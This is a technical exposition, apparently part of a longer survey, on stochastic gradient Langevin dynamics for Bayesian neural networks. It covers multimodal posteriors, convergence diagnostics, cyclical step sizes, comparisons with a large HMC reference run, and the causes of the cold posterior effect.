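Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared plain and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on a small transformer language model with four layers of eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They estimated λ for individual heads at different points in training, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. With RMSProp, the λ curves were similar to each other over a wider range of step sizes, and the loss had fewer spikes.

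The two samplers also failed differently when the step size was too large. The RMSProp version returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. Repeating the estimate at several step sizes is therefore especially important with plain SGLD. The true λ is unknown for this model, so the comparison between the samplers is based on how stable and consistent their estimates were.

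Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and how they work, use these estimates to follow a model's development, and they use local sampling to estimate how individual training examples influence a model. Changes in λ during training often coincide with qualitative changes in the model's behaviour, and researchers have applied the method to language models with up to 100 million parameters. For tracking development, whether λ has risen or fallen often matters more than its exact value. In the larger deep linear networks, the RMSProp and Adam versions ranked pairs of networks correctly by λ over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did.

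## How much of a network's posterior does the chain reach?

A neural network's posterior has an enormous number of modes, so a sampler can describe the region around one of them accurately and still miss most of the posterior. Many modes are copies that make identical predictions, so missing them does no harm. Others make different predictions, and a chain that never reaches them will usually understate the uncertainty. In a run of practical length, plain SGLD tends to stay in the mode where it starts.

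### Copies and real alternatives

Most of the copies come from swapping hidden units. The order of the units doesn't affect the output, so a layer of h units has h! equivalent arrangements, or about 3×10⁶⁴ for 50 units. In a network with tanh units, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged, which multiplies the number of copies by 2^h. The copies all have the same likelihood and, under the usual Gaussian prior, the same prior probability, so the posterior repeats exactly around each one.

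Every copy contributes the same prediction, so averaging predictions over all of them gives the same result as averaging over one. Averaging the weights would be a mistake. Suppose a chain visits two copies in which two hidden units have incoming weights of 1 and −3, in opposite orders. Averaging gives both units a weight of −1, which matches neither copy.

The modes that matter for uncertainty fit the training data about equally well but compute different functions. One network might recognise trucks mainly by their wheels and another by their outline. Both would do well on ordinary photographs, but they could disagree about a truck with its wheels hidden.

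### Why crossings are rare

A chain moving from one mode to another has to pass through weights that fit the data less well. If U is the negative log posterior and ΔU is how far U rises between the mode and the lowest crossing point, the density at the crossing point is e^(−ΔU) times the density at the mode. A chain that samples correctly visits the crossing point in proportion to its density, so the number of steps between crossings grows roughly as e^ΔU. A rise of 10 multiplies the number of steps by about 22,000, and a rise of 20 by about 485 million.

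Barriers this large arise easily in a neural network because U sums the loss over all training examples. If the mean loss at the crossing point is only 0.001 higher than at the mode, ΔU is 50 for a dataset of 50,000 examples, and e^50 is about 5×10²¹. Doubling the dataset would square that factor.

This estimate assumes a single route between the modes. A network has many weights, so there may be a way around the barrier. *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) describes mode connectivity, the property that separate modes are joined by simple paths along which the training error stays low. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that modes are more connected in the deeper layers. But researchers find such paths by searching for them, and a random walk may still take a very long time to find a narrow one.

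Larger steps make barriers easier to cross. In the Gaussian model, gradient noise increased the chain's variance by a factor of about 1 + εV/4. If the increase were equal in every direction, it would act like raising the temperature T from 1 to that factor, and the waiting time would grow as e^(ΔU/T). At T = 10, a barrier of 50 would multiply the waiting time by about 150 instead of 5×10²¹. But the chain would then sample a distribution that is much too wide. With steps small enough to sample one mode accurately, the chain usually can't leave that mode.

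### Checking whether chains agree

A single chain gives little warning that it is stuck, so the standard diagnostics compare several chains with different starting points. The best known is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For long chains, the version used by Izmailov and colleagues is approximately

R-hat ≈ 1 + (1 + 1/M) · B/W,

where M is the number of chains, B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains sample the same distribution for long enough, B approaches zero and R-hat approaches 1.

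Suppose three chains give average probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that an image shows a cat, and the samples within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then B is 0.09, W is 0.01 and R-hat is 13, so the chains clearly disagree. With three chains, R-hat reaches 1.1, a common threshold, when the standard deviation of the chains' averages is about 27% of the standard deviation within a chain.

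R-hat can be computed for each weight or for each predicted probability, and the results can conflict. If two chains sit in relabelled copies of the same solution, R-hat is high for their weights even though their predictions match perfectly. For most uses, only the predictions matter. *Connecting the Dots* argues that the classical diagnostics are unfit for neural networks and develops new ones that allow for different variances in different layers.

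Two simpler measures compare predictions directly. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which two sets of samples give the same most likely class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. If one chain gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an input and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they agree on the class, but their total variation on that input is 0.2.

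None of these measures can detect a mode that every chain has missed.

### Raising the step size again and again

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use large steps to leave a mode and small steps to sample the next one. They divide a run into M cycles and set the step size to

ε = (ε₀/2) [cos(πr) + 1],

where r is the fraction of the current cycle that the chain has completed. The step size starts at ε₀, falls slowly at first, passes ε₀/2 halfway through and approaches zero at the end. Then it jumps back to ε₀.

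Each cycle has an exploration phase and a sampling phase. During exploration, while r is below a threshold β, the algorithm is ordinary SGD with no injected noise, so only gradient noise and the large steps move it to a new region. During sampling, the algorithm injects noise and saves samples.

The paper's first test was a two-dimensional distribution with 25 Gaussian modes on a grid. Neighbouring modes are 2 apart and have a standard deviation of 0.17, so the density halfway between them is about one ten-millionth of the peak density. In 50,000 steps, a plain SGLD chain covered 1.8 modes on average, and a cyclical one (cSGLD) covered 6.7. The reported averages for four chains together are 18 modes with SGLD and 24.4 with cSGLD. The figure of 18 is puzzling, because the paper also shows a run of four SGLD chains that found only 4 modes.

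The two chains differed in more than the shape of their step schedules. The cyclical chain began each cycle with steps 1.5 times the largest stable step for a Gaussian of this width, so it overshot and was likely to leave its mode without climbing the barrier. The plain chain started just below the stability limit, and its steps then shrank. Under the stated schedules, the cyclical chain simulated about 150 times as much diffusion time over the whole run. A constant step of moderate size would therefore probably keep some of its advantage. Cyclical steps also helped on logistic regression, which has only one mode. On one dataset, they raised the effective sample size from 492 to 978 out of 5,000.

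Zhang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. The run of 200 passes through the data had four cycles, and they saved three samples from each. These are the percentages of test images that each method classified wrongly:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.29 | 23.61 |
| SGLD | 5.20 | 23.23 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 4.46 | 20.83 |
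| cSGLD | 4.29 | 20.55 |

A snapshot ensemble uses the same cyclical schedule but injects no noise and saves one network per cycle. It achieves over 80% of cSGLD's improvement over SGD on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit therefore comes from visiting four solutions, and sampling around them adds a little more. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, cyclical SGHMC and the snapshot ensemble both reached 77.1% accuracy, though cyclical SGHMC had a slightly better log-likelihood.

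The small contribution of sampling is unsurprising given the settings. On CIFAR-10, sampling took up the last fifth of each cycle, when the steps are so small that they make up only 1.3% of the cycle's total step size. On CIFAR-100, it took up the last 6% of each cycle and less than 0.04% of the total step size. The temperature was only about 0.0045, so the injected noise had less than 1% of the variance needed to sample the posterior. These experiments show that cycling produces diverse networks, but they provide little evidence of how well it samples the posterior.

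There is good evidence that the cSGLD samples are diverse. The 12 samples formed four clusters in weight space, while samples from ordinary SGLD formed one. Zhang and colleagues also found that test error rose sharply along the straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles. That rise alone does not show that the networks compute different functions, because it would usually also appear between two copies of the same network that differ only in the order of two units. Halfway between those copies, the two units are identical, so the network has in effect lost one and would usually fit worse. The lower error of the averaged predictions is stronger evidence that the functions differ, because averaging the predictions of exact copies would leave them unchanged.

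Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence result for the cyclical schedule, but the proof leaves out the exploration phase. Their bound contains a constant that depends on how quickly the diffusion approaches the posterior. They don't calculate this constant, and it can be enormous if the barriers are high.

### Running several chains

Independent chains don't have to cross barriers, but each must find a good region from scratch. On CIFAR-10, combining four plain SGLD chains of 200 passes each gave an error of 4.15%, compared with 4.29% for a single cyclical chain that used a quarter of the computation. With only 100 passes per chain, the error rose to 5.11%. When Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed total of 200 passes into five parts, five separate chains had an error of 7.38%, compared with 4.33% for one chain with five cycles. Each new cycle starts from a network that already works.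 Combining four cyclical chains of 200 passes each gave the lowest error, 4.09%.

Recent methods start each chain from a separately trained network. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that chains with ordinary random starts easily get stuck in regions of low probability. Their method, MILE, trains a deep ensemble and runs one microcanonical chain from each member, using full-data gradients. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 steps of sampling. The warm-up allows larger numerical errors at first to encourage exploration, then gradually lowers the limit. Sommer and colleagues liken this to running one cycle of the cyclical schedule on each of many chains in parallel. MILE was up to ten times as fast as ensembles based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, and its predictions were as good or better.

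Sommer and colleagues (2026), who introduced pSMILE, the minibatch sampler based on the same dynamics, also found that sampling around trained networks improves their predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the average log probability of the correct label was −0.303 for a deep ensemble, −0.260 for pSMILE and −0.258 for cSGLD. These averages correspond to a typical probability of 74% for the deep ensemble and 77% for the two samplers. With a vision transformer on a smaller set of photographs, the typical probability was 37% for the deep ensemble and 46% for both samplers, although cSGLD was slightly less accurate than the deep ensemble. Single pSMILE chains, which don't use repeated cycles, also matched single cSGLD chains on CIFAR-10.

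If chains start in different modes and never cross between them, their combined samples give an average of local posteriors, weighted by how often the optimiser finds each mode rather than by the mode's posterior probability. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, but training finds each of them half the time. The combined samples will be split evenly between the two, however long the chains run.

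Cyclical sampling has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues propose weighting each cycle by the harmonic mean of its samples' likelihoods, but the worst-fitting sample almost entirely determines that mean. If three samples have log-likelihoods of −1,000, −1,010 and −1,020, the first two have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues also suggest equal weights, because the samples in their network experiments had similarly high likelihoods. But two modes of equal height can hold very different amounts of probability if one is wider.

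### A very long HMC run

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC run on 512 TPU chips as a reference to find out how close such methods come to the posterior. Their main image network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 images and separately on CIFAR-100. They used a network with convolutional and recurrent layers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They also tested small networks with one hidden layer on five regression datasets.

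They adapted the image network to make its posterior well defined and smooth. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one example depend on the others in its minibatch, with a method that treats each example separately. They also used smooth activation functions and left out the usual data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images. Accuracies are therefore lower than in the ResNet-18 experiments above.

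Each HMC sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 full-data gradient steps and about an hour. Three chains each discarded 50 samples and kept 240, so 720 were kept in total. Together, the chains needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

HMC needs such long trajectories partly because the data constrain most individual weights very little. Their posteriors were about as wide as the prior, which had a standard deviation of 0.45 on CIFAR-10. With the study's SGLD settings, a step size of 10⁻⁶ and minibatches of 80, a weight constrained only by the prior takes roughly 400 to 800 passes through the data to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value, depending on how the step size is defined. The 9,000 sampling passes therefore cover only about 11 to 23 such periods, although the complete SGLD run was 20 times as long as an ordinary training run.

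The HMC chains mixed better in predictions than in weights. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

A single chain nevertheless produced varied predictions. On some test images, its samples switched between probabilities near 1 and near 0 for the correct class. For the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains large connected regions with many different functions, and that HMC can move through them. An SGLD chain moves in a random walk, so it may not be able to do the same.

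### How SGLD compared with HMC

Izmailov and colleagues compared the predictions of methods that need less computation with those of HMC on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other corruptions. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it shows how closely the reference chains match each other. Accuracy and agreement are percentages.

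| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 0.203 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| Cyclical SGHMC with preconditioning | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 0.205 |
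| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 0.334 |

SGLD was almost as accurate as HMC on ordinary images, but the two predicted different classes for 8.5% of them. Cyclical SGHMC came closest to HMC on both test sets. This comparison used T = 1, unlike the original experiments with cyclical sampling, so it is better evidence that cycles help a chain reach more of the posterior.

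SGLD and the deep ensemble were about equally close to HMC. The paper's text describes the deep ensemble as better than SGLD and SGHMC in total variation on ordinary images, but its results show a small advantage for the two samplers. On corrupted images, the deep ensemble agreed with HMC slightly more often, while SGLD and SGHMC again had lower total variation. The deep ensemble came this close to HMC even though it is not designed to sample the posterior, which suggests that much of SGLD's closeness to HMC comes from averaging several good networks.

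SGLD's predictions were slightly less confident than HMC's. Finite steps and gradient noise could explain this if they spread the chain too widely, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

### Unfamiliar images, corrupted images and temperature

HMC also did fairly well at detecting images from other datasets. The study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used the average network's confidence in its top class as the detector. The AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random outside image as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image, was 0.857 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 for photographs of house numbers. The deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both, and a specialised detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.882 and 0.991.

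On corrupted images, HMC was the least accurate method in the table, nearly eight percentage points behind SGLD. Individual HMC samples fit the training data less well than networks trained with SGD. Averaging the samples' predictions makes up for this on ordinary images, but apparently not on corrupted ones. In a smaller experiment with noisy handwritten digits, an SGD network was about 60% accurate at one noise level, while a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 eliminated this difference.

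High accuracy on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence that a method samples the posterior well. Among the samplers in the table, those that matched HMC most closely on corrupted images were generally less accurate on them than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that earlier successes of approximate Bayesian methods on such data may be a sign that those methods approximated the posterior poorly.

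HMC did not need a lower temperature on ordinary test data. For the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, although lower temperatures improved calibration slightly. In CIFAR-10 runs with the code from an earlier study in which cold posteriors had performed better, lowering T to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with data augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit of cold posteriors to augmentation.

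### Did the reference itself converge?

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the published HMC samples and found that all three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% under some types of corruption. The 90% is consistent with the 94% in the table, because agreement among three separate chains is a stricter requirement than agreement between one chain and the average of the other two.

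Some disagreement would occur by chance, since each chain has only 240 samples. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues created artificial chains by drawing samples at random, with replacement, from the first HMC chain. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every test set. The real chains disagreed far more, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that each one missed part of the range of predictions the posterior allows.

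The resampling test probably understates the role of chance. It treats the 240 samples as independent, but if successive samples resemble each other, the chain's average is less precise than it would be with independent samples. Some of the disagreement could then come from chains that reached the same regions but had not spent enough time there. The top classes for a corrupted image may also have nearly equal probabilities, so that a small change in probability changes the predicted class. In either case, a single chain's prediction for these images is unreliable, even after an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that important regions could remain undiscovered.

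On ordinary test images, the HMC reference is still good enough to show that SGLD has errors of its own. SGLD's total variation distance from HMC was 0.110, compared with 0.074 between the HMC chains. But a difference as small as the one between SGLD (0.110) and the deep ensemble (0.115) doesn't show which method better approximates the true posterior, because the reference could be wrong by more than 0.005.

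On corrupted images, the exact distance between SGLD and HMC is much less informative. HMC's low accuracy there is harder to dismiss, because it varied by only about one percentage point between chains, while SGLD's was nearly eight points higher. Incomplete mixing could explain that gap only if all three chains had missed the same, more robust regions of the posterior.

It is also unclear how much of the posterior a useful method needs to reach. Sharma and colleagues ran HMC on small regression networks and varied how many weights they sampled, fixing the rest at their trained values. As they sampled more weights, predictions improved at first and then levelled off. When the test data came from a gap in the training data, sampling more weights eventually made the predictions worse.

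The HMC results give SGLD users a reason to compare several chains on the kinds of input for which the uncertainty matters. Chains that agree on the ordinary test set can still disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and someone who runs only one chain would miss this.

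## Why do practitioners often turn the noise down?

Many published SGLD runs inject less noise than sampling the posterior requires, because the averaged predictions are often more accurate that way. A temperature T sets the amount of noise:

θ ← θ + (ε/2) g + η, with η drawn from N(0, εT),

where g is the minibatch gradient of the log posterior. T = 1 gives ordinary SGLD and T = 0 gives SGD. As the argument for the Langevin diffusion showed, noise of this strength makes the chain sample a density proportional to p(θ | D)^(1/T), apart from the usual step-size error. When T is below 1, the density is called a cold posterior. It peaks at the same weights as the posterior but falls off more steeply around them.

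Reducing the step size ε shrinks the gradient term along with the noise, so it leaves the target distribution unchanged and is not a substitute for cooling.

### What cooling does to predictions

Suppose a network classifies inputs as A or B, and the probability of class A is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's raw output. For one unfamiliar input, z has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 across the posterior samples. If the posterior is Gaussian and z depends linearly on the weights, cooling to temperature T multiplies the variance of z by T without changing its mean.

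| Temperature T | Standard deviation of z | Average probability of A | Samples that choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 81% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 95% | practically none |

At T = 1, about one sample in six predicts B, which lowers the average to 81%. At T = 0.01, nearly all the samples agree, and their average almost matches the prediction from the single best setting of the weights.

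Cooling also shifts probability toward the modes with higher peaks. If two modes have the same width but one peak is half as high, the lower one holds half as much probability as the other at T = 1. At T = 0.01, it holds 1/2¹⁰⁰ as much. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes the limit of T → 0 as a deep ensemble, with all the probability on isolated points at the modes. Strictly, only the highest peaks keep any probability in this limit, but a cold chain can hardly cross between modes, so separate runs still resemble a deep ensemble.

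### Cooling everything or only the likelihood

A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. A tempered likelihood leaves the prior alone:

p(D | θ)^(1/T) p(θ).

At T = 1/5, this is the posterior for a dataset that contains every example five times. To sample it with the update above, we multiply the prior's part of the gradient by T.

With a Gaussian prior, the two versions differ only in the prior's width, because raising a Gaussian with variance γ² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance Tγ². A cold posterior is therefore the same as a tempered likelihood with a narrower prior, whose standard deviation is a tenth of the original at T = 0.01. Comparing cold posteriors at different temperatures without adjusting the prior changes both the weight on the likelihood and the effective width of the prior.

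### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) showed how much cooling can matter in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews, the two kinds of network that Izmailov and colleagues later studied with HMC. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Their sampler was a form of SGLD with momentum, cyclical step sizes and a preconditioner that they re-estimated once per pass through the data. The CIFAR-10 run took 1,500 passes and produced 27 networks.

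At temperature T = 1, the CIFAR-10 ensemble classified 88.2% of test images correctly, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.2%. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the ensemble beat both the T = 1 ensemble and the SGD network. For the film reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved calibration on both tasks.

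Earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to them. According to Wenzel and colleagues, Li and colleagues ran preconditioned SGLD at a temperature of 1/√N because of an implementation mistake, and Zhang and colleagues used a T of about 0.0045 in their cyclical experiments, which was also unintended at first. Papers on variational inference had done something similar by giving less weight to the term that keeps the approximation close to the prior, which amounts to tempering the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

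If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. The effect therefore means at least one of the three is wrong.

### Was the sampler at fault?

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their chains moved at the intended temperature, T. The kinetic temperature, computed from the velocities, has a known distribution when the simulation is accurate. With both preconditioning and cyclical steps, 98.9% of the measurements on CIFAR-10 fell inside the interval that should contain 99%. Without either, only 67.6% did. They also computed the average of θ·∇U divided by the number of weights, where U is the negative log posterior. This value should equal T, and was 0.94 with both techniques and 1.7 with neither. Both checks test local accuracy well, but a chain that never leaves one mode can pass them.

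They also compared the sampler with HMC on small networks, using data generated from the model itself so that T = 1 had to be best. Both methods did best at T = 1, but the test used full-data gradients, so it could not show whether gradient noise was the cause.

Gradient noise could produce a cold posterior effect because it acts as extra heat. At temperature T, the stationary variance in the one-weight Gaussian model becomes

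s = (T + εV/4) / (A(1 − εA/4)).

In the toy model with ε = 4×10⁻⁶, cooling to T = 0.01 makes the chain sample the true posterior more accurately, lowering its variance from 2.02 to 1.02 times the correct value. If cooling helped real networks for the same reason, larger minibatches should have removed the need for it. Wenzel and colleagues found that a T below 1 was best on CIFAR-10 at every minibatch size they tried, from 32 to 256. The smallest minibatches, which have the most gradient noise, gave the best log-likelihood.

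More samples would not have made T = 1 match the lower temperatures either. Extrapolating to an infinite ensemble at T = 1 only lowered the mean cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 from about 0.36 to 0.34, which is still worse than at low temperatures. Sampler error may contribute in some runs, but it is a weak explanation for the main result.

### Data augmentation

Augmenting images with random crops and flips looks harmless in SGLD, but it changes the distribution that the chain samples. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out how. Suppose each image x has K versions, t₁(x) to t_K(x), and each step picks one at random. The average gradient for that image is

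(1/K) Σ ∇log p(y | tⱼ(x), θ), with the sum running over the K versions.

This is the gradient of a likelihood in which each version counts as only 1/K of an example. If the network treated the versions as unrelated inputs, the original image would have only 1/K of its normal influence, equivalent to raising the likelihood to a temperature of K. Setting T = 1/K would undo this. If all K versions were identical, augmentation would change nothing, and setting T = 1/K would count the same label K times. Real augmentations lie between these cases, so the right correction depends on how similarly the network responds to the versions.

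The experiments fit this account well. Kapoor and colleagues sampled a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation. Test log-likelihood was best at T = 1 with simple flips (K = 2), at a T between 0.01 and 0.1 with crops (K around 100), and at a T of 0.0001 or less with AugMix, which combines many distortions.

Removing augmentation often removes the effect, as Izmailov and colleagues found with the original sampling code. Noci, Roth and colleagues used the same code in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) and found T = 1 close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. When Wenzel and colleagues ran their own test without augmentation or batch normalisation, cooling raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and left the log-likelihood unchanged. They called this result slightly inconclusive, but the gain is much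 smaller than the original effect.

Augmentation cannot be the only cause, because the film-review model used none and still benefited from cooling. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models with valid likelihoods for augmented data, including one that averages the network's predictions over all versions of an image, and cooling still helped. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labelled the images by looking at every possible crop.

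### Labels that leave little doubt

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the cold posterior effect to the way people build datasets. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If one labeller says "cat" with probability p, all S do with probability p^S. The likelihood for an accepted image is therefore the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, the same as tempering it with T = 1/S.

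This also answers the objection that a tempered likelihood isn't a proper probability because it doesn't sum to one. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and T = 1/2, the tempered values are 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82. In Aitchison's model, the missing 0.18 is the probability that two labellers disagree and the image is discarded. A full analysis would include the discarded images, but published datasets rarely contain them.

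Aitchison tested the idea with SGLD on Galaxy Zoo 2, where about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. One training set contained random galaxies, and the other contained the galaxies volunteers agreed on most. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set and by roughly 20% on the random set. Adding wrong labels to CIFAR-10 made the effect disappear and eventually reverse. In another test, training on all 50 or so labels per image almost eliminated the effect. This last result is weak evidence for the theory because, as Aitchison acknowledges, 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as cooling does.

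Curation alone does not seem to cause the cold posterior effect. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are curated, yet Noci and colleagues found no effect on either without data augmentation. When they simulated labellers with trained networks, the effect appeared only if they curated the test set as well as the training set.

Kapoor and colleagues make a broader argument that the standard softmax likelihood assumes too much label noise. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, all combinations of class probabilities are equally plausible for an image. After one label, the expected probability of that class is

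(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T),

where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes this is only 2% at T = 1, but 50.5% at T = 0.01. A network's prior does not treat all combinations as equally plausible, so the 2% is an illustration and not a forecast. But it shows that one label with an ordinary likelihood may be weak evidence, even when the labels are almost always right.

Their alternative keeps T = 1 and adds a preference for confident predictions on the training images, whichever class the network predicts. With this noisy Dirichlet model, accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 was nearly the same at every temperature, while the standard likelihood needed T = 0.001. The model makes the assumption about noise explicit, but users have to choose the strength of the preference, and the best value changed with the amount of label noise.

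### The prior

The usual Gaussian prior can describe a network poorly. When Wenzel and colleagues sampled ResNet-20 weights from a Gaussian prior, each resulting network assigned most CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and the effect became stronger in larger fully connected networks.

Cooling the whole posterior moves samples towards its peak, which may be a good solution even if the prior allows too many poor ones around it. In a Gaussian posterior over d weights, a typical sample's negative log posterior is about dT/2 above the minimum, where T is the temperature. With many weights, most of the probability at T = 1 can lie in a vast region of mediocre fits. Cooling doesn't reduce the prior's weight relative to the data, because it raises the prior and the likelihood to the same power.

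Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for better priors in the weights of trained networks. Fully connected networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones, and priors with this heavy-tailed shape removed or reversed the cold posterior effect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights in a filter were correlated. A prior with such correlations improved a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made the cold posterior effect slightly stronger. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the effect in the fully connected networks was small to begin with, about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

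Noci and colleagues tested the prior's role by training on random subsets of SVHN. The log-likelihood is a sum over examples while the log prior counts once, so the prior has more influence when the dataset is smaller. The cold posterior effect was absent on the full dataset but appeared on the subsets, and it was strongest on the smallest, which had 4,096 images. Curation can't explain this, because a random subset is just as curated as the full dataset. In a toy problem where a straight line separates two classes best, averaging predictions at T = 1 gave a more complicated boundary than averaging them at a lower temperature.

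Data augmentation is the explanation with the clearest mechanism and the best evidence for the large effects on image data, but it does not explain the results on small datasets. Noci and colleagues produced the effect separately with augmentation, artificial curation and small datasets, and they do not expect a single fix.

### What newer work adds

The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects several of these causes through underfitting. It proves that a misspecified prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the T = 1 posterior underfits. This explains why lowering the temperature appears to fix such different mistakes. The result also fits the earlier statistical literature, which mostly recommended temperatures above 1 for models that overfit.

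The cold posterior effect also depends on the approximation method. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared variational inference, the Laplace approximation and ensembles whose members repel one another. They tested four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without data augmentation. The effect was pronounced for variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, mixed for Laplace and weaker for the ensembles. Changing the prior made little difference. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) offers an explanation for the variational result, which is that the approximation can spread predictions too widely and cooling can partly correct this.

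Neither result transfers directly to SGLD, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. Heavy-tailed priors helped when Fortuin and colleagues used them with a minibatch sampler, so SGLD users still have reason to try such priors.

Cooling is also no replacement for a better sampler. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) compares SGHMC with a modified version on CIFAR-10 and related test sets, and the modified version does better at every temperature tried.

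*Priors Matter* (2025) reports that Bayesian neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures. It describes cooling as "deliberately underestimating uncertainty". It also cites a proof that tempering stops affecting predictive performance with enough data and under several other conditions, but large neural networks may never have that much data.

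### Reading the uncertainty from a cold chain

Samples drawn at T below 1 are less spread out than the posterior defined by the user's prior and likelihood, so calling their spread "the posterior uncertainty" is wrong unless the user adopts a different model.

The thesis on cold posteriors shows that they are often proper Bayesian posteriors for a different likelihood and prior, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that a cold posterior can reflect our beliefs about clean labels more faithfully than the posterior at T = 1. This defence is convincing when the user has a reason for the chosen temperature, such as a known labelling process or an estimate of how much augmentation weakens each label. It is much less convincing when the user chose T = 0.0001 because it performed best on a validation set. On Aitchison's account, that temperature would mean that 10,000 labellers all agreed. Aitchison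 also warns that a need for heavy tempering may indicate a problem with the prior or the sampler.

A tuned temperature is best treated as a setting that improves predictions, like weight decay. Validation data can show that probabilities are well calibrated on similar inputs, but not how much the samples should disagree about unfamiliar ones, where cooling may remove the disagreement the user wanted. In the two-class example, a T of 0.01 would hide the one sample in six that predicted B.

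The choice of score also matters. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) presents a way to choose the temperature without sampling at every candidate value, and its test log-likelihoods are comparable to those from a full search. It also concludes that the best temperature can differ between tasks. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning T on validation data, but caution that they chose their other settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured classification over uncertainty estimation.

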